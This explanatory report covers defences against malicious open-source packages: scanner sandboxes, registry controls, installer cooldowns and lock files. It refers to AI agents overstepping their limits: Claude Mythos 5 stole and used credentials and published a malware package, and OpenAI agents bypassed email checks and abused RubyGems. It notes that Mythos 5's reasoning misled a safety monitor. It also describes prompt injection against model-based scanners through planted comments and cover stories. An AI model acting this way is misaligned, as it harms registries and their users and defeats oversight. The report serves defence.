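A scanner needs some credentials to collect jobs and save results, but it can run the package without giving it access to them. Package Analysis, which was still flagging malicious packages in March 2026, separates running the package from handling jobs and results. A worker takes a package from the queue, runs it in a gVisor container nested inside another container, and puts the results in storage. A separate program loads the results into the public database. Only the worker and this program need access to storage.

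The outer container in this design must run in "privileged" mode, which gives it broad access to the host. A package that broke out of gVisor would gain that access too. The host should therefore also be disposable and hold only the credentials needed for the queue and the storage.

The security company SafeDep borrowed ideas from Package Analysis but built its own system, partly because it found Package Analysis too closely tied to Google's infrastructure. SafeDep's *Dynamic Malware Analysis of Open Source Packages at Scale* describes running packages on dedicated machines, with no secrets in the sandbox and no access to the internal network. A monitor outside the container watches the package's system calls, and a separate program saves them to a database. The system produced more than 12 million records in under two weeks.

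SafeDep openly described the risks that remained. Its machines still held a token for the system that manages them, and SafeDep wrote that an attack using the token would be "interesting" to observe. It had planned a separate private network but not yet built one. It also accepted that a flaw in the underlying virtual machines could expose its whole infrastructure.

When monitoring runs outside the sandbox, results can leave through a one-way channel. The recorder can add to a store but cannot read from it, and nothing returns to the sandbox. Programs that read the results should still treat them as untrusted input, because an attacker who wrote the package can control the file names, commands and messages in them.

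A separate network stops a package from attacking production systems from inside the sandbox, but it would not have stopped Mythos 5 from logging in to the vendor's database over the internet with a stolen password. A separate cloud account helps prevent such logins only if its credentials give no access to anything outside the account.

Limiting what a credential can do gives more protection than shortening how long it lasts. Mythos 5 collected and used the credentials over about a hundred actions, or roughly 35 minutes at the pace estimated earlier, so credentials valid for an hour could have worked the whole time. A credential that could only add files to a results store could not have opened a database, however long it lasted.

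Operators can also plant decoy passwords and access keys, which give no access but trigger an alarm when someone tries to use them. If a package sends out a decoy, that is strong evidence of theft, though a legitimate error-reporting tool might also send the contents of environment variables. An attempt to log in with a decoy has far fewer innocent explanations.

In the July case the model used the credentials it collected, so a decoy among them might well have alerted the vendor the same day, nine days before Anthropic sent its notices. But decoys work badly beside real credentials, because the attacker may try a real one first.

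### Whether to let traffic out

Operators disagree about whether a package should have internet access while it is being scanned. SafeDep deliberately allows it. It even lets a package give a stranger live control of the sandbox, so that it can record what happens next, and relies on a strict time limit to end the session. Gordon and Gibler's *The expanding threat landscape* reports that Chainguard, which supplies vetted packages, instead runs install scripts with the network blocked and looks for attempts to connect to the internet.

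Blocking network access during scans would have stopped the July leak with little loss of detection. If a package collects environment variables at installation and tries to send them to an unfamiliar address, the scanner can report the attempt even if the connection fails. Blocking reduces detection more when a harmless-looking installer downloads the harmful program, because the scanner can't examine a program that was never downloaded. Some malware may also do nothing if it cannot connect, so the recording of the scan would show nothing suspicious.

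It is also hard to block all network traffic. SafeDep's *Catching the Silent Threat* notes that every installation makes network connections, if only to the registry. A sealed sandbox therefore needs either the package and its dependencies in advance or a local mirror, and code can get out through a mirror, as OpenAI's agents did in July. DNS lookups can also carry data, as Birsan's test packages showed in 2020 by using them to report back. Blocking web traffic but allowing these lookups therefore still lets data out.

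Even if an open sandbox contains nothing to steal, an attacker can use it to attack other people's machines or make it fetch web pages for an agent, as RubyDoc's servers did in May.

A simulated network is a compromise in which a fake server answers the package's requests, records what the package tries to send and lets nothing out. However, if the package tries to download a second program, the fake server cannot supply it without already having a copy. With a recorded network, a separate machine downloads the program once and replays it in later runs. That first request can carry stolen data in its address, so it is safe only if the sandbox held nothing but decoys.

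For most packages, a blocked run is probably enough. An operator can save open or recorded runs for the few packages whose later stages are worth knowing, and do those runs only in sandboxes with no real credentials.

Sandboxes also need to be realistic, because some malware behaves differently when it detects a build server. Wiz describes an attack on RubyGems on 18 and 19 July 2026, the same weekend as mlflow-ui. The malware checked for about 30 environment variables that CI services set, so that it could avoid build servers and run on developers' laptops. A sandbox that looked like a CI job would probably have recorded nothing harmful.

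One attacker released four versions of the malware in nine hours, and the last ran as soon as a program loaded it. A scanner that only installs packages, as SafeDep's did at first, would miss code that runs only when loaded. The security company Upwind describes PyPI malware that checks for a sandbox before it gathers credentials. Operators can make a sandbox look like a real machine by adding ordinary user names, plausible files and well-placed decoys, but each takes work to keep convincing.

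### Scanners that use language models

A language model can read code and judge what it is for, which static rules do badly. *Surviving the Router* (2026) tested this on add-on skills for AI agents. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA missed all 32 malicious skills when they used static rules alone. Adding a language model helped, but the best combination still missed 5 of 24 skills made with the researchers' main method. The small Qwen3.8-27B did better than GPT-5.4 with both scanners.

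The researchers did not design their attacks to fool scanners, so a determined attacker might do better. But they tested only one harmful payload, and the results may not carry over to ordinary packages.

Models also have trouble detecting a malicious package when the harmful part isn't in the package itself. *MalTotal* (2026), which presents a detector for many programming languages, reports such packages among those its detector missed. With stricter instructions, the model might catch more of them, but it would probably also flag more harmless packages.

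A package can also contain text that its author wrote for the model. The model receives its instructions and the code in the same input, so a comment in the code can influence the verdict. *CASHEWS* (2026), a tool that prepares npm packages for language-model scanners, assumes that attackers will try this and that they may also pad a package so that it takes a lot of compute to read. It does not treat such text as proof of malice, because harmless packages can contain similar material.

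Crude commands to ignore previous instructions work less and less often. *ALIBI* (2026) cites malware from 2025 that contained such a command, which the model analysing it detected and did not follow. ALIBI instead gives the model a cover story that presents a suspicious program as a legitimate security tool and offers innocent reasons for its behaviour. The model follows its instructions and reasons coherently but reaches the wrong conclusion. The test used compiled programs, but a package's description and comments could easily contain the same kind of story.

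Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's offline monitor in a similar way, and the monitor did much better once researchers hid that reasoning from it. A scanner could likewise remove comments and descriptions before its model judges the code.

Withholding a package's description from the scanner loses a useful clue, because malicious packages often misdescribe themselves. A scanner presented at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, uses one model to look for inconsistencies in descriptions and another to weigh more than 30 indicators from static scans. The second model marks the package as malware or passes it to a person. An operator could use the description and still have the code judged separately, by having one model judge the code alone and another compare that judgement with the description.

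The model should also be as restricted as the package. If the model can run commands with the scanner's credentials, a misleading comment in the package could cause a leak even if the package never runs. Trickest checks its agent's answer before adding it to the record, and leaves the case unresolved if the answer is incomplete.

### What a 1% error rate means

A scanner's false-positive rate is the share of harmless packages that it wrongly flags. The acceptable rate depends on how many packages it scans. *One Detector Fits All* describes a detector tuned to a rate of 0.1% for PyPI, which kept false alarms to two a day. For a company that used only 1,596 packages, a rate of 10% produced just 1.24 false alarms a day.

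At the 700 to 800 new projects a day that PyPI reported in spring 2026, a 1% rate gives

0.01 × 700 = 7 to 0.01 × 800 = 8 false alarms a day,

or roughly 2,600 to 2,900 a year. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, counts more than 2,800 malware reports to PyPI in about a year. A single scanner that reported everything it flagged could therefore double PyPI's reports with false alarms alone. Larson also puts new projects at more than 900 a day, which would make it at least nine false alarms.

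If the scanner caught about 2.5 malicious packages a day, as the detector in the PyPI trial did, about three in four of its alerts would be false. Reviewers could still cope, since most reports in 2024 took them under a minute. Automatic quarantine based on the same scanner would be much worse, because it would block seven or eight legitimate new projects every day.

New versions of existing projects add far more false alarms. At Trickest's figure of 100,000 releases a day on npm and PyPI, a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 1,000 a day. Scanners have improved a good deal since a test in Chainguard's *Hunting malware on package repositories* found double-digit false-positive rates, enough to give PyPI's maintainers thousands of alerts a week.

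A high false positive rate does little harm in a static filter that only decides which packages go to a sandbox, since each false positive causes one unnecessary run. Operators can accept many false positives at that stage and require far fewer before reporting or blocking a package.

### Sharing verdicts instead of running everything

If a few scanners ran each package and shared what they found, the others would not need to run it. OpenSSF's *Malicious Packages*, a public database of reports in a common format, already lets companies look up other people's findings. If only three of the fifteen scanners, picked at random, had run mlflow-ui, the leaking one would have had a one-in-five chance of being among them.

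Slow detection has been a problem. The speakers at BSides said their scanner found malware five minutes after publication on average, compared with more than ten days for OpenSSF. They were promoting their own method, and the figures are from early 2025. The mlflow-ui record appeared within an hour of the upload, but that was still too late to help.

When several scanners rely on one verdict, they also share its mistakes. Suppose three scanners each miss 21% of attacks, as the best combination in *Surviving the Router* did. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same attack less than 1% of the time (0.21³ ≈ 0.009), but if two of them copy the third, all three miss the same 21%. Real scanners are somewhere in between, and those that use the same language model may be deceived by the same cover story.

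Copying would also weaken PyPI's automatic quarantine, because reports from three firms provide no more evidence than one if all three consulted the same database. Trickest guards against this by recording where each claim came from, and it does not call a package malicious based on a database entry alone.

Scanners could instead share recordings of how a package behaves in a sandbox, as Package Analysis does, and let each firm reach its own verdict. But if the malware did nothing harmful in that sandbox, the package will look harmless to every firm that reads the recording. It would be better to use several different sealed sandboxes, such as one that looks like a laptop and another that looks like a build server. However, security firms compete to find malware first, so they have little commercial reason to wait for someone else's recording.

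## Controls at the registry

Every package passes through its registry before a scanner or a CI job can fetch it, so registries have the earliest chance to stop a harmful one. But they have few people to do this work. PyPI has over 700,000 projects and a million users, and Hopper (2026) reports in *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person* that it has one full-time safety engineer, helped by a handful of volunteer administrators and outside reporters.

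The table lists the controls roughly in the order they apply to a package and shows what each did, or would have done, in three of the cases.

| Control | Where it exists in late 2026 | RubyGems, May | LiteLLM, March | mlflow-ui, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks on disposable email | PyPI | Little, as the agents got around email confirmation | Nothing | Delayed the upload |
| Sign-up limits and freezes | PyPI, RubyGems | Helped end the flood | Nothing | Nothing, for a single account |
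| Two-factor login | PyPI, npm, RubyGems | Little | Nothing, as a stored token bypasses it | Nothing |
| Trusted Publishing | PyPI, npm, RubyGems (optional) | Protected its users from the key leak | Would have left no PyPI token to steal | Nothing |
| Namespaces | npm, gem.coop | Nothing | Nothing | Would have worked only if the setup guide had used one |
| Staged release | npm (optional); planned for PyPI | Nothing | Would have worked if approval needed more than the token | Nothing |
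| Hold before release | gem.coop, as a test | Would have made the agents' method too slow | Would have worked if a scanner caught it in time | Almost nothing |
| Automatic quarantine | PyPI | Little | Might have shortened the exposure | Ended the exposure, but too late to stop the leak |
| Status markers | PyPI | Nothing | Could have stopped some caches | Little |
| No new files after 14 days | PyPI, since July | Nothing | Nothing, as the attacker used new versions | Nothing |

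### Opening an account

PyPI checks each new email address against a public list of disposable mail services and its own block list. Administrators add to the block list when they find abuse, which sometimes shuts out many honest users too. PyPI's *Prohibiting Outlook email domains* (2024) announced a ban on new Outlook and Hotmail addresses because bots were registering accounts in bulk. A year later, PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) described a campaign that had opened more than 250 accounts and published over 1,500 projects. A limit on uploads per account would have caught little of this campaign, because it averaged only about six projects per account and many honest developers publish more.

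Since October 2026, PyPI has used a better reputation check that rejects email addresses it identifies as disposable. Outlook users can register again, according to PyPI's *Checking email reputation, and allowing Outlook again* (2026). In July, Claude Mythos 5 used a disposable address from a mail service that PyPI had not blocked. The new check might have rejected that address, but the model would probably have kept looking for another.

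Further delay could have prevented the upload. The session ended about 480 actions after it, so the model would have run out of time if getting an account had taken about 36% more actions. But PyPI did not set the session's length, and a longer session would have removed the benefit.

The model never managed to get a phone number, which it thought it needed to open a mailbox. PyPI accepts any valid email address and acknowledges that this leaves part of account security to the mail provider. Its sign-up is therefore only as strict as the least strict provider it accepts. If PyPI itself had required a phone number, this run would probably have ended without an upload.

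Requiring a phone or identity check for everyone would still have serious drawbacks. PyPI would have to protect personal data on a million people, some contributors could not or would not comply, and a criminal with money can buy a phone number. The check would not have stopped the attack on LiteLLM, because the attacker used the project's own credentials.

On RubyGems, the agents bypassed the email check. Mend.io notes in *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* that account reputation didn't help either, because the accounts had not existed the day before. The remaining option was to freeze registrations, which RubyGems did for 3 days and 20 hours, according to Pingoru's *RubyGems Outage History*, a copy of the registry's status notices. About 18 hours after the freeze began, RubyGems announced that the spam had stopped.

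Freezing registration does not stop accounts that already exist. Adlam notes in *RubyGems May Attack* that existing users could still publish throughout the freeze, and by Mend.io's count thousands of malicious accounts already existed. The flood probably ended because RubyGems also blocked those accounts. SecurityWeek reported that RubyGems planned to tighten its limits on new accounts and turn on a web firewall before it reopened registration. Even so, agents uploaded another batch in June. It is unclear whether they used new accounts or old ones that the clean-up had missed.

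### Proving who is publishing

PyPI has required two-factor login for publishing since the start of 2024, and *Cool down before you install* (Shibata, 2026) lists it among RubyGems' existing defences. The second factor is often a short code that an app computes from a stored secret and the current time. A program can compute the code as easily as a person can, and Claude must have met PyPI's requirement before it published mlflow-ui. Two-factor login helps to show that whoever logs in also opened the account, but it doesn't identify them.

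One-time codes can also be phished. In July 2025, attackers lured PyPI maintainers to a copy of its login page at a lookalike address. PyPI (2025) explains that an attacker between the user and the real site can pass on the code before it expires. Four people fell for it, and the attackers created two publishing tokens and uploaded two malicious releases of a package called num2words. Hardware security keys resist this attack because the browser ties the key's response to the genuine web address. They would not have protected LiteLLM in March, because a build server can upload with a stored token and no second factor.

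Trusted Publishing lets a project publish to PyPI without a stored token. The project's owner first registers the repository and workflow that may publish it. When that workflow runs, the CI service gives it a signed token that identifies the repository and workflow. The workflow sends this token to PyPI, which checks the signature and compares the details with what the owner registered. If they match, PyPI returns a short-lived upload token.

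PyPI also keeps a record of the identity tokens it has accepted so that no one can use the same token twice. An audit that PyPI (2026) published in April found that each token's entry expired slightly before PyPI would have stopped accepting the token. To exploit the gap, an attacker would have had to copy a token and reuse it almost at once. PyPI has fixed 12 of the audit's 14 findings and considers the other two relatively low risks.

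Attestations use the same identity, and PyPI publishes them so installers can verify them. PyPI values them partly as a warning signal, since a release without its usual attestation is likely to draw more scrutiny.

According to Hopper's figures, more than 50,000 PyPI projects use Trusted Publishing. They make up about 7% of all projects but account for over 20% of uploaded files, so adoption seems more likely among projects that publish often. Most uploads still depend on a credential that someone could steal and use much later.

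Trusted Publishing would have protected LiteLLM's PyPI token in March. It would also have helped on RubyGems, where Adlam notes that the caching error did not expose short-lived publishing credentials. It would not have helped against mlflow-ui, because the model could in principle have set up its own repository and published from there with a valid attestation. An attestation identifies a package's source but does not establish that the source is trustworthy.

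PyPI also inspects the structure of uploaded files. Two programs can unpack the same malformed archive differently, so a scanner might check harmless files while an installer unpacks others. PyPI (2025) began rejecting archives built to exploit this after someone discovered that uv, a popular installer, unpacked some archives differently from other tools. PyPI has since made its checks stricter. None of the three cases depended on such an archive.

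In November 2026 RubyGems fixed a flaw that might have let anyone with a publishing key run code on the server that handles uploads. The maintainers managed to do this in local tests, according to ThreatRoundup's *One Push Key Was All It Took to Run Code on RubyGems.org* (2026). They found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out, because their logs did not go back far enough. The same problem had limited the search for stolen API keys in July. Keeping logs longer would be a fairly cheap improvement.

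### Who may use a name

PyPI gives a name to whoever claims it first. A filter for names that resemble popular ones can catch misspellings. But mlflow-ui is a natural name for an add-on to MLflow, so a filter strict enough to block it would also block many genuine add-ons.

Namespaces are more reliable because they make the owner part of a package's name, and only the owner can publish in them. npm has namespaces, and so does gem.coop, an alternative Ruby registry created by former maintainers of RubyGems. As an example of the problem they address, gem.coop describes a gem called aws-sdk-malware, which users might wrongly assume came from Amazon's cloud division.

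The fictional company in the July exercise would have been safe only if it had owned a namespace and its setup guide had used the full package name, because anyone could still have registered the plain name. A real company whose old guides use plain names can register those names itself. A registry could also reserve nonexistent package names that installers often request, which would cover some of the names that AI models invent. That would not have protected mlflow-ui, because the only user expected to request it was simulated.

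### Staged releases and holds

On PyPI, a file becomes public as soon as it is uploaded. Under PEP 694, a proposed standard under discussion since 2022, a publisher would add files to a draft release, test the draft by installing it from a preview address, and then publish all the files at once. In July 2026, PyPI was still waiting for the Python community to agree on the standard. npm already has a similar, optional process in which an owner approves each release.

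A draft stage stops an attacker only if publishing the draft requires something the attacker doesn't have. If the stolen LiteLLM token could both upload and publish, the attacker would have needed just one more step. If publishing had also required a maintainer's hardware key, the March releases would have remained drafts. An agent that publishes from its own account, as in the other two cases, can approve its own draft.

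A registry could go further and hold every new package for a day or two, so that scanners can check it before users install it. gem.coop is testing something similar. It copies gems from RubyGems in real time, but its test server hides each one until it has been public on RubyGems for 48 hours. This differs from a true hold, because other people can install the gem there in the meantime and may discover that it is harmful.

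A hold on mlflow-ui would have prevented almost none of the known harm, because the fifteen systems that ran the package were apparently all scanners, and scanners would have received it during the hold. A hold could still help indirectly by letting the registry limit early access to scanners that keep real credentials out of a package's reach. At present, anyone can read the public feed and run whatever appears there.

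The agents on RubyGems published a script, had RubyDoc run it, and collected the result from a second package. If RubyGems had held each package for 48 hours before RubyDoc could access it, one lookup would have taken at least four days. Similar agents on the German wiki were working on timed tasks, so a delay that long would probably have made the method useless.

A hold would have helped LiteLLM only if it applied to new versions of existing projects. The first report of the malware in March came from an engineer whose own machine had run it. No user would have run it during a hold, so detection would have depended on scanners. Package Analysis may have flagged version 1.82.8 about 23 minutes after its upload, so a hold of a few hours could have been long enough if somebody had acted on the finding.

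Staffing is the biggest practical problem. According to ThreatRoundup, people published 29,100 gems on RubyGems between 5 October and 4 November, or about 940 a day. A 48-hour hold would keep nearly 1,900 of them waiting at any time. Reviewing each gem for one minute would take almost 16 hours a day, and a package that nobody has reported would probably take longer. PyPI receives over 10,000 files a day, which would occupy more than 20 full-time reviewers at one minute each.

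RubyGems has roughly 190,000 gems, and Ruby Central's technical lead writes in Alpha-Omega's post *Scaling Ruby's defenses with AI* that "you cannot audit them all". Ruby Central was hiring a small security team that spring to concentrate on the most critical gems. A registry of that size would have to release each held package automatically unless a scanner flagged it. An attacker could then wait out the hold with malware that stays inactive for a few days.

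Holds also delay security fixes. Attackers can often read a fix in a project's public source code and exploit the flaw before users can install the new version. A registry could exempt urgent fixes, but someone who had hijacked a project could claim the exemption too.

The maintainers of both large registries have so far preferred to let users decide whether to wait before installing a new release. RubyGems introduced dependency cooldowns as an optional setting in June, and Shibata describes them as an addition to existing defences. PyPI also recommends cooldowns, but warns that they are not "a silver bullet", because people sometimes need the latest version immediately. Optional cooldowns seem better than a registry-imposed hold for updates to established packages, since users can override their own settings without asking an administrator. The case for a hold is stronger for a new project's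 first release, because hardly anyone depends on it yet and a few hours' delay would do little harm.

### Automatic quarantine

PyPI automatically quarantines a project once reports from trusted reporters carry enough weight, as happened with Telnyx in March. The block on mlflow-ui came too late to stop the leak, since one scanner running the package once was enough to cause it.

A member of the RubyGems security team removed the first batch of packages after confirming that it was malicious. Quarantining single packages would have been a weak defence, because each had served its purpose once RubyDoc had run it, so blocking the accounts was more useful.

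Automatic quarantine also creates a new way to attack a project. PyPI's quarantine hides the whole project, so people can't install older, clean versions either. LiteLLM has about 1,700 installs a minute, so a false quarantine that took an hour to reverse would block roughly 100,000 of them. An attacker could trigger one by taking over trusted reporters' accounts, or by getting the project to include harmless code that several scanners mistake for malware.

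Requiring two reports makes honest mistakes much rarer. Suppose two scanners each wrongly flag 1% of the roughly 750 new projects a day. If their mistakes are unrelated, the expected number of projects that both wrongly flag is

0.01 × 0.01 × 750 = 0.075 a day,

or about one every 13 days. If both rely on the same database or language model, it could approach seven or eight a day. The requirement is also weaker against deliberate deception, because code that fools one scanner may well fool another.

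Waiting for more reports has a cost too. During the LiteLLM attack, each minute of quarantine would have blocked about 1,700 installs and prevented about 780 malicious downloads. If one malicious download does as much harm as *k* failed installs, quarantine is worthwhile when the probability *p* that the reports are right satisfies

*p* > 1,700 / (780 × *k*).

If a malicious download is 100 times as bad as a failed install, *p* needs to be only about 2%; if it is ten times as bad, about 22%. PyPI can therefore reasonably act on fairly weak evidence against a popular package, as long as someone can quickly reverse a mistake. Blocking only the suspect release would make mistakes less disruptive, but PyPI would also have to stop the account from uploading another.

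Mirrors and company caches may hold copies of a package that PyPI has blocked. PyPI therefore uses the PEP 792 standard to publish a machine-readable status (active, archived or quarantined) for each project. A cache that checks this status can stop supplying a quarantined package. After PyPI quarantined LiteLLM, this could have protected some companies whose caches checked the status, but it doesn't help machines that have already run the malware.

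### Old releases

Until July 2026, anyone who could publish a project on PyPI could add files to its old releases. With a stolen token, an attacker could have put a malicious file into a version that users had trusted for years. Releases that contained only source code were especially vulnerable, because pip would have chosen a newly added pre-built file over the source.

PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says that nobody is known to have abused the ability to add files later. The idea came up in January 2024 but stalled because some projects relied on late uploads to support new versions of Python. Discussion resumed after the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks.

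PyPI's staff then measured how many projects a limit would affect. According to *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a discussion on the Python community's forum, in a little over a year 1,295 projects had added a file to a release at least 14 days after it came out. A seven-day limit would have affected 1,611 projects, and a one-day limit 2,478. Among 15,000 leading packages, only 56 had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release.

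At a packaging summit that spring, participants broadly agreed that such projects could publish a new version instead. Hopper wrote in May that the summit proposal was for a seven-day lock and that no such lock would arrive in 2026. PyPI merged the 14-day lock on 8 July.

The rule would not have affected the LiteLLM attack, but it blocks another attack that the same stolen token would have made possible. Releases remain unprotected for their first two weeks, and users cannot yet check whether a release is closed. In the forum discussion, some maintainers complained that the rule disrupted their practice releases on TestPyPI, PyPI's separate test registry, where they upload the same version repeatedly.

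### Whether agents should declare themselves

Kitts and colleagues found "oai" in the names of hundreds of RubyGems packages. It was a label of sorts, but anyone could have put it in a package name. A useful label would need a signature from the AI developer.

Such a signature could work like Trusted Publishing. The platforms it accepts on PyPI, such as GitHub and GitLab, vouch for a workflow, and an AI developer could similarly vouch that an upload came from one of its agents. The registry could then apply one limit to all of that developer's agents and would know whom to contact.

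Labels would help registries manage agents that follow the rules, but they would rarely stop a misbehaving agent, which could avoid them. Mythos 5, which got its account through a disposable mailbox, would probably not have asked for a labelled one. A registry could make labels compulsory, but it would still have to distinguish an undeclared agent from a person. It would also need to define what counts as an agent's upload, since developers may let an agent prepare a release and then publish it themselves.

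Test registries are more useful if an agent can reach nothing else. TestPyPI is unsuitable for hacking exercises because it is public too. An exercise that involves publishing malware needs an imitation registry inside the sealed environment. The practices that Anthropic set out for outside evaluators in August come close to requiring one, because they include no internet access by default and a check that each exercise can be solved. If the designers did intend the model to publish mlflow-ui, a sealed exercise without a registry would fail that check.

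AI developers and registries already have some contact. Anthropic supplies the model that Ruby Central uses to look for flaws in important gems, according to Alpha-Omega. But in May, RubyGems had no way to ask AI developers whether the packages were theirs. A shared list of security contacts would cost very little, and with one, RubyGems could have sent the package names to every large developer on the first day. The answer would have been useful only if OpenAI could search its agents' records quickly.

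Disclosure has depended largely on each company's choices. Anthropic says it has notified all affected parties, though it is unclear whether it counts PyPI as one. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the German wiki incident only after Reuters wrote about it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. According to Lowenstein Sandler, OpenAI later reviewed the Hugging Face intrusion and found four compromised accounts on four other public services.

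A legal duty to notify would apply to the company, so it would still hold if the company's agent misbehaved. The duty should name registries explicitly, because a company might otherwise notify only the organisations whose data its agent took. Anthropic tells evaluators to alert a human and end a run that leaves its scope, but its practices include no step for warning an outside service. The duty should also require companies to search their agents' records, because if it began only when a company discovered an incident, companies could reduce what they had to report by searching less.

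## Controls in installers and build systems

The large registries publish almost everything immediately, so the people who install packages have to decide how long to wait before installing a new release and what to let a package do. Many now leave this to coding agents, which choose and install dependencies without anyone reading the list. A written policy has little effect in that case, but a setting in the installer or build system applies whether a person or an agent runs the command.

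### What a three-day wait does

To choose a version of a package, an installer looks up which versions exist and when they appeared on the registry. With a dependency cooldown of three days, it ignores anything younger and takes the newest version that remains. If no version is old enough, the install fails.

Both main Python installers can refuse recently published versions, using the setting "exclude-newer" in uv or "uploaded-prior-to" in pip. PyPI advises people to set this for the whole machine, because a setting in one project's file covers only that project. Among the JavaScript installers, pnpm has refused versions less than 24 hours old by default since April 2026, according to Stéphane Robert's blog, while npm's cooldown is off by default. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced in July that Dependabot would wait three days before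 proposing an upgrade.

In March, PyPI quarantined LiteLLM after two and a half hours and Telnyx after less than four. A three-day cooldown would have kept both off every machine that used it. Datadog Security Labs calculates that 12 hours would have been enough for axios and Nx, though only barely for Nx, because two of its minor packages stayed up for almost that long. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 well-known attacks from 2018 to 2026, most of which a cooldown could have filtered out.

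Reviews like this make cooldowns look more effective than they are, because they include only attacks that somebody noticed. Datadog also warns that patient attackers may write malware that stays inactive until the cooldown ends. GitHub seems too pessimistic in listing compromised build systems among the things a cooldown does little against, because a cooldown's effectiveness depends more on how fast somebody notices the malware than on how it got in. Attackers compromised LiteLLM's build system in October, for example, and PyPI still blocked the release within two hours.

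A cooldown would have done nothing about mlflow-ui, since the scanners that ran it exist to fetch new packages.

Few projects adopted Dependabot's cooldown while it was optional. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) followed 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot from July 2025 to April 2026. Only 135 (9%) adopted the cooldown. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automated checking tool. Most adopters set a single delay, usually seven days, and didn't use the finer controls. Beyond these 135, one repository misspelled the setting's name, so its cooldown had no effect. These findings suggest that a sensible default protects more projects than a flexible option does.

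### Who finds the malware if everyone waits

The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that a cooldown works only because other people install the package first and get hacked. Those people did not volunteer for this. Someone who typed "pip install litellm" at the wrong moment, for example, had never heard of cooldowns. The essay proposes that the registry instead hold every release for a few days, as the Linux distribution Debian does.

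William Woodruff, who made an early case for cooldowns, replied in a discussion of the essay that people who wait rely on security companies, which have a commercial reason to find malware quickly. He said scanning firms, not victims, had detected the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks.

He seems to be wrong about LiteLLM. According to the timeline in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, a FutureSearch engineer's laptop downloaded version 1.82.8 at 10:58 UTC, six minutes after the upload. The engineer investigated because a bug made the malware start so many copies of itself that the laptop became unusable. InfoQ (2026) reports the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that without the bug the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer.

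The 13 user reports PyPI received are weaker evidence that detection depends on users. The first arrived at about the time FutureSearch sent its email. FutureSearch published a warning at 12:02 and shared it on programming forums two minutes later, so several of the 13 may have come from people who had read the warning rather than found the malware on their own. The reports probably still helped PyPI act faster.

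Karpathy may also be underestimating the scanners. Package Analysis appears to have flagged version 1.82.8 before anyone reported it, and mlflow-ui was removed before any ordinary user is known to have installed it. Scanners already make nearly all the detections of harmful code in obscure packages.

Some malware will still behave differently in a sandbox and reveal itself only on a real machine, so it is worth asking how much later users would find it if most of them waited. Suppose that nine in ten of LiteLLM's affected installs had been under a cooldown. The first victim able to recognise the problem might then have turned up after 60 minutes instead of six. If everything else had taken as long as it did, the exposure time would have grown from 152 minutes to 206, and downloads would have fallen from about 780 a minute to 78:

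78 × 206 ≈ 16,000 downloads, compared with 119,000.

Detection gets slower, but the number of victims still falls by 87%. This is only an illustration, because the six-minute figure comes from one lucky case. The number of victims should still fall in other cases as long as investigating and reporting take a good share of the total time, because those steps don't get slower when fewer people install the package.

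If everyone waited three days, malware that scanners had missed would reach everyone on the fourth day. Different waiting times avoid this, and they already exist, since pnpm waits one day, Dependabot three and many projects seven. The essay's complaint about fairness is harder to answer, because someone still installs each release first, and it tends to be whoever knows least about the settings. Making cooldowns the default in pip and npm would help those people most. Woodruff agrees that a queue at the registry would be the better design, but thinks getting registries to run one would be much harder.

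### Security fixes that cannot wait

Like a hold at the registry, a cooldown delays security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, another update bot, therefore skip the cooldown by default when an upgrade fixes a known vulnerability. Users of pip and uv can set the wait to zero for a single install and name the exact version they want. npm has added a list of packages to exempt and a warning that appears when the cooldown blocks a fix recommended by its audit command.

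The bots can recognise a fix only if somebody has announced it as one. If a maintainer repairs a flaw without publishing an advisory, the release waits out the cooldown like any other. Urgency can also be faked, and one participant in the discussion of the essay imagines an attacker spreading false news of a vulnerability so that people override their cooldowns to install the "fix".

A coding agent might override the cooldown just to finish its task after an install fails. The setting is safer somewhere the agent cannot edit, such as a company's own package proxy.

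### Fixing exactly what gets installed

A lock file lists the exact version of every dependency, including indirect ones, with a hash of each file. A hash is a short string computed from the file's contents, so any change to the file changes the hash. The installer fetches only the listed versions and rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. PyPI says the list made by pip's "freeze" command is not a lock file, because it has no hashes. Without hashes, an attacker who can add a file to an old release can still get that file installed by people who have pinned that version.

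Lock files and other forms of version pinning protected roughly half of LiteLLM's installs in March. But a lock file covers only its own project. The copy that crashed the engineer's laptop came in through a tool that his code editor had started automatically, which installed the newest version of LiteLLM available.

A hash check will also accept a harmful file if that was the file locked. Update bots change lock files, and people don't always review the changes. Tanaka and colleagues cite an earlier study in which other software automatically merged 8% of Dependabot's proposals. A lock file works best with a cooldown on updates, so that each new version has been public for a few days before it is locked.

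Build steps also need to be pinned. In the tj-actions and Trivy attacks, the attackers moved existing tags to malicious commits. They can't change what a commit identifier refers to, because it is computed from the commit's contents, so a workflow that pins an action to a commit keeps running the same version. Christian Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* reports that the group behind the Trivy attack also moved the tags of a widely used release action in June 2026. A cooldown may not help against this kind of attack, because the version number can already be a year old when an attacker moves the tag.

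Pinning an action does not pin the other actions it calls, which it may reference by tag. The build of changed-files ran the attacker's code through such an indirect dependency. In March, GitHub (2026) announced plans to make workflow dependencies predictable. GitGuardian describes the central idea as a new section in the workflow file that locks both direct and indirect actions, much as a lock file does for packages.

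### Limiting what a build can run and reach

pnpm began blocking install scripts in January 2025, eighteen months before npm. The security company Socket says that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation.

Before npm 12, code could run during installation even with scripts turned off. A package can list a dependency that comes straight from a Git repository, and that dependency could include a configuration file that set which program npm ran as Git (GitHub, 2026). npm 12 blocks Git dependencies unless the user allows them, and GitHub applied the same rule to packages from arbitrary web addresses.

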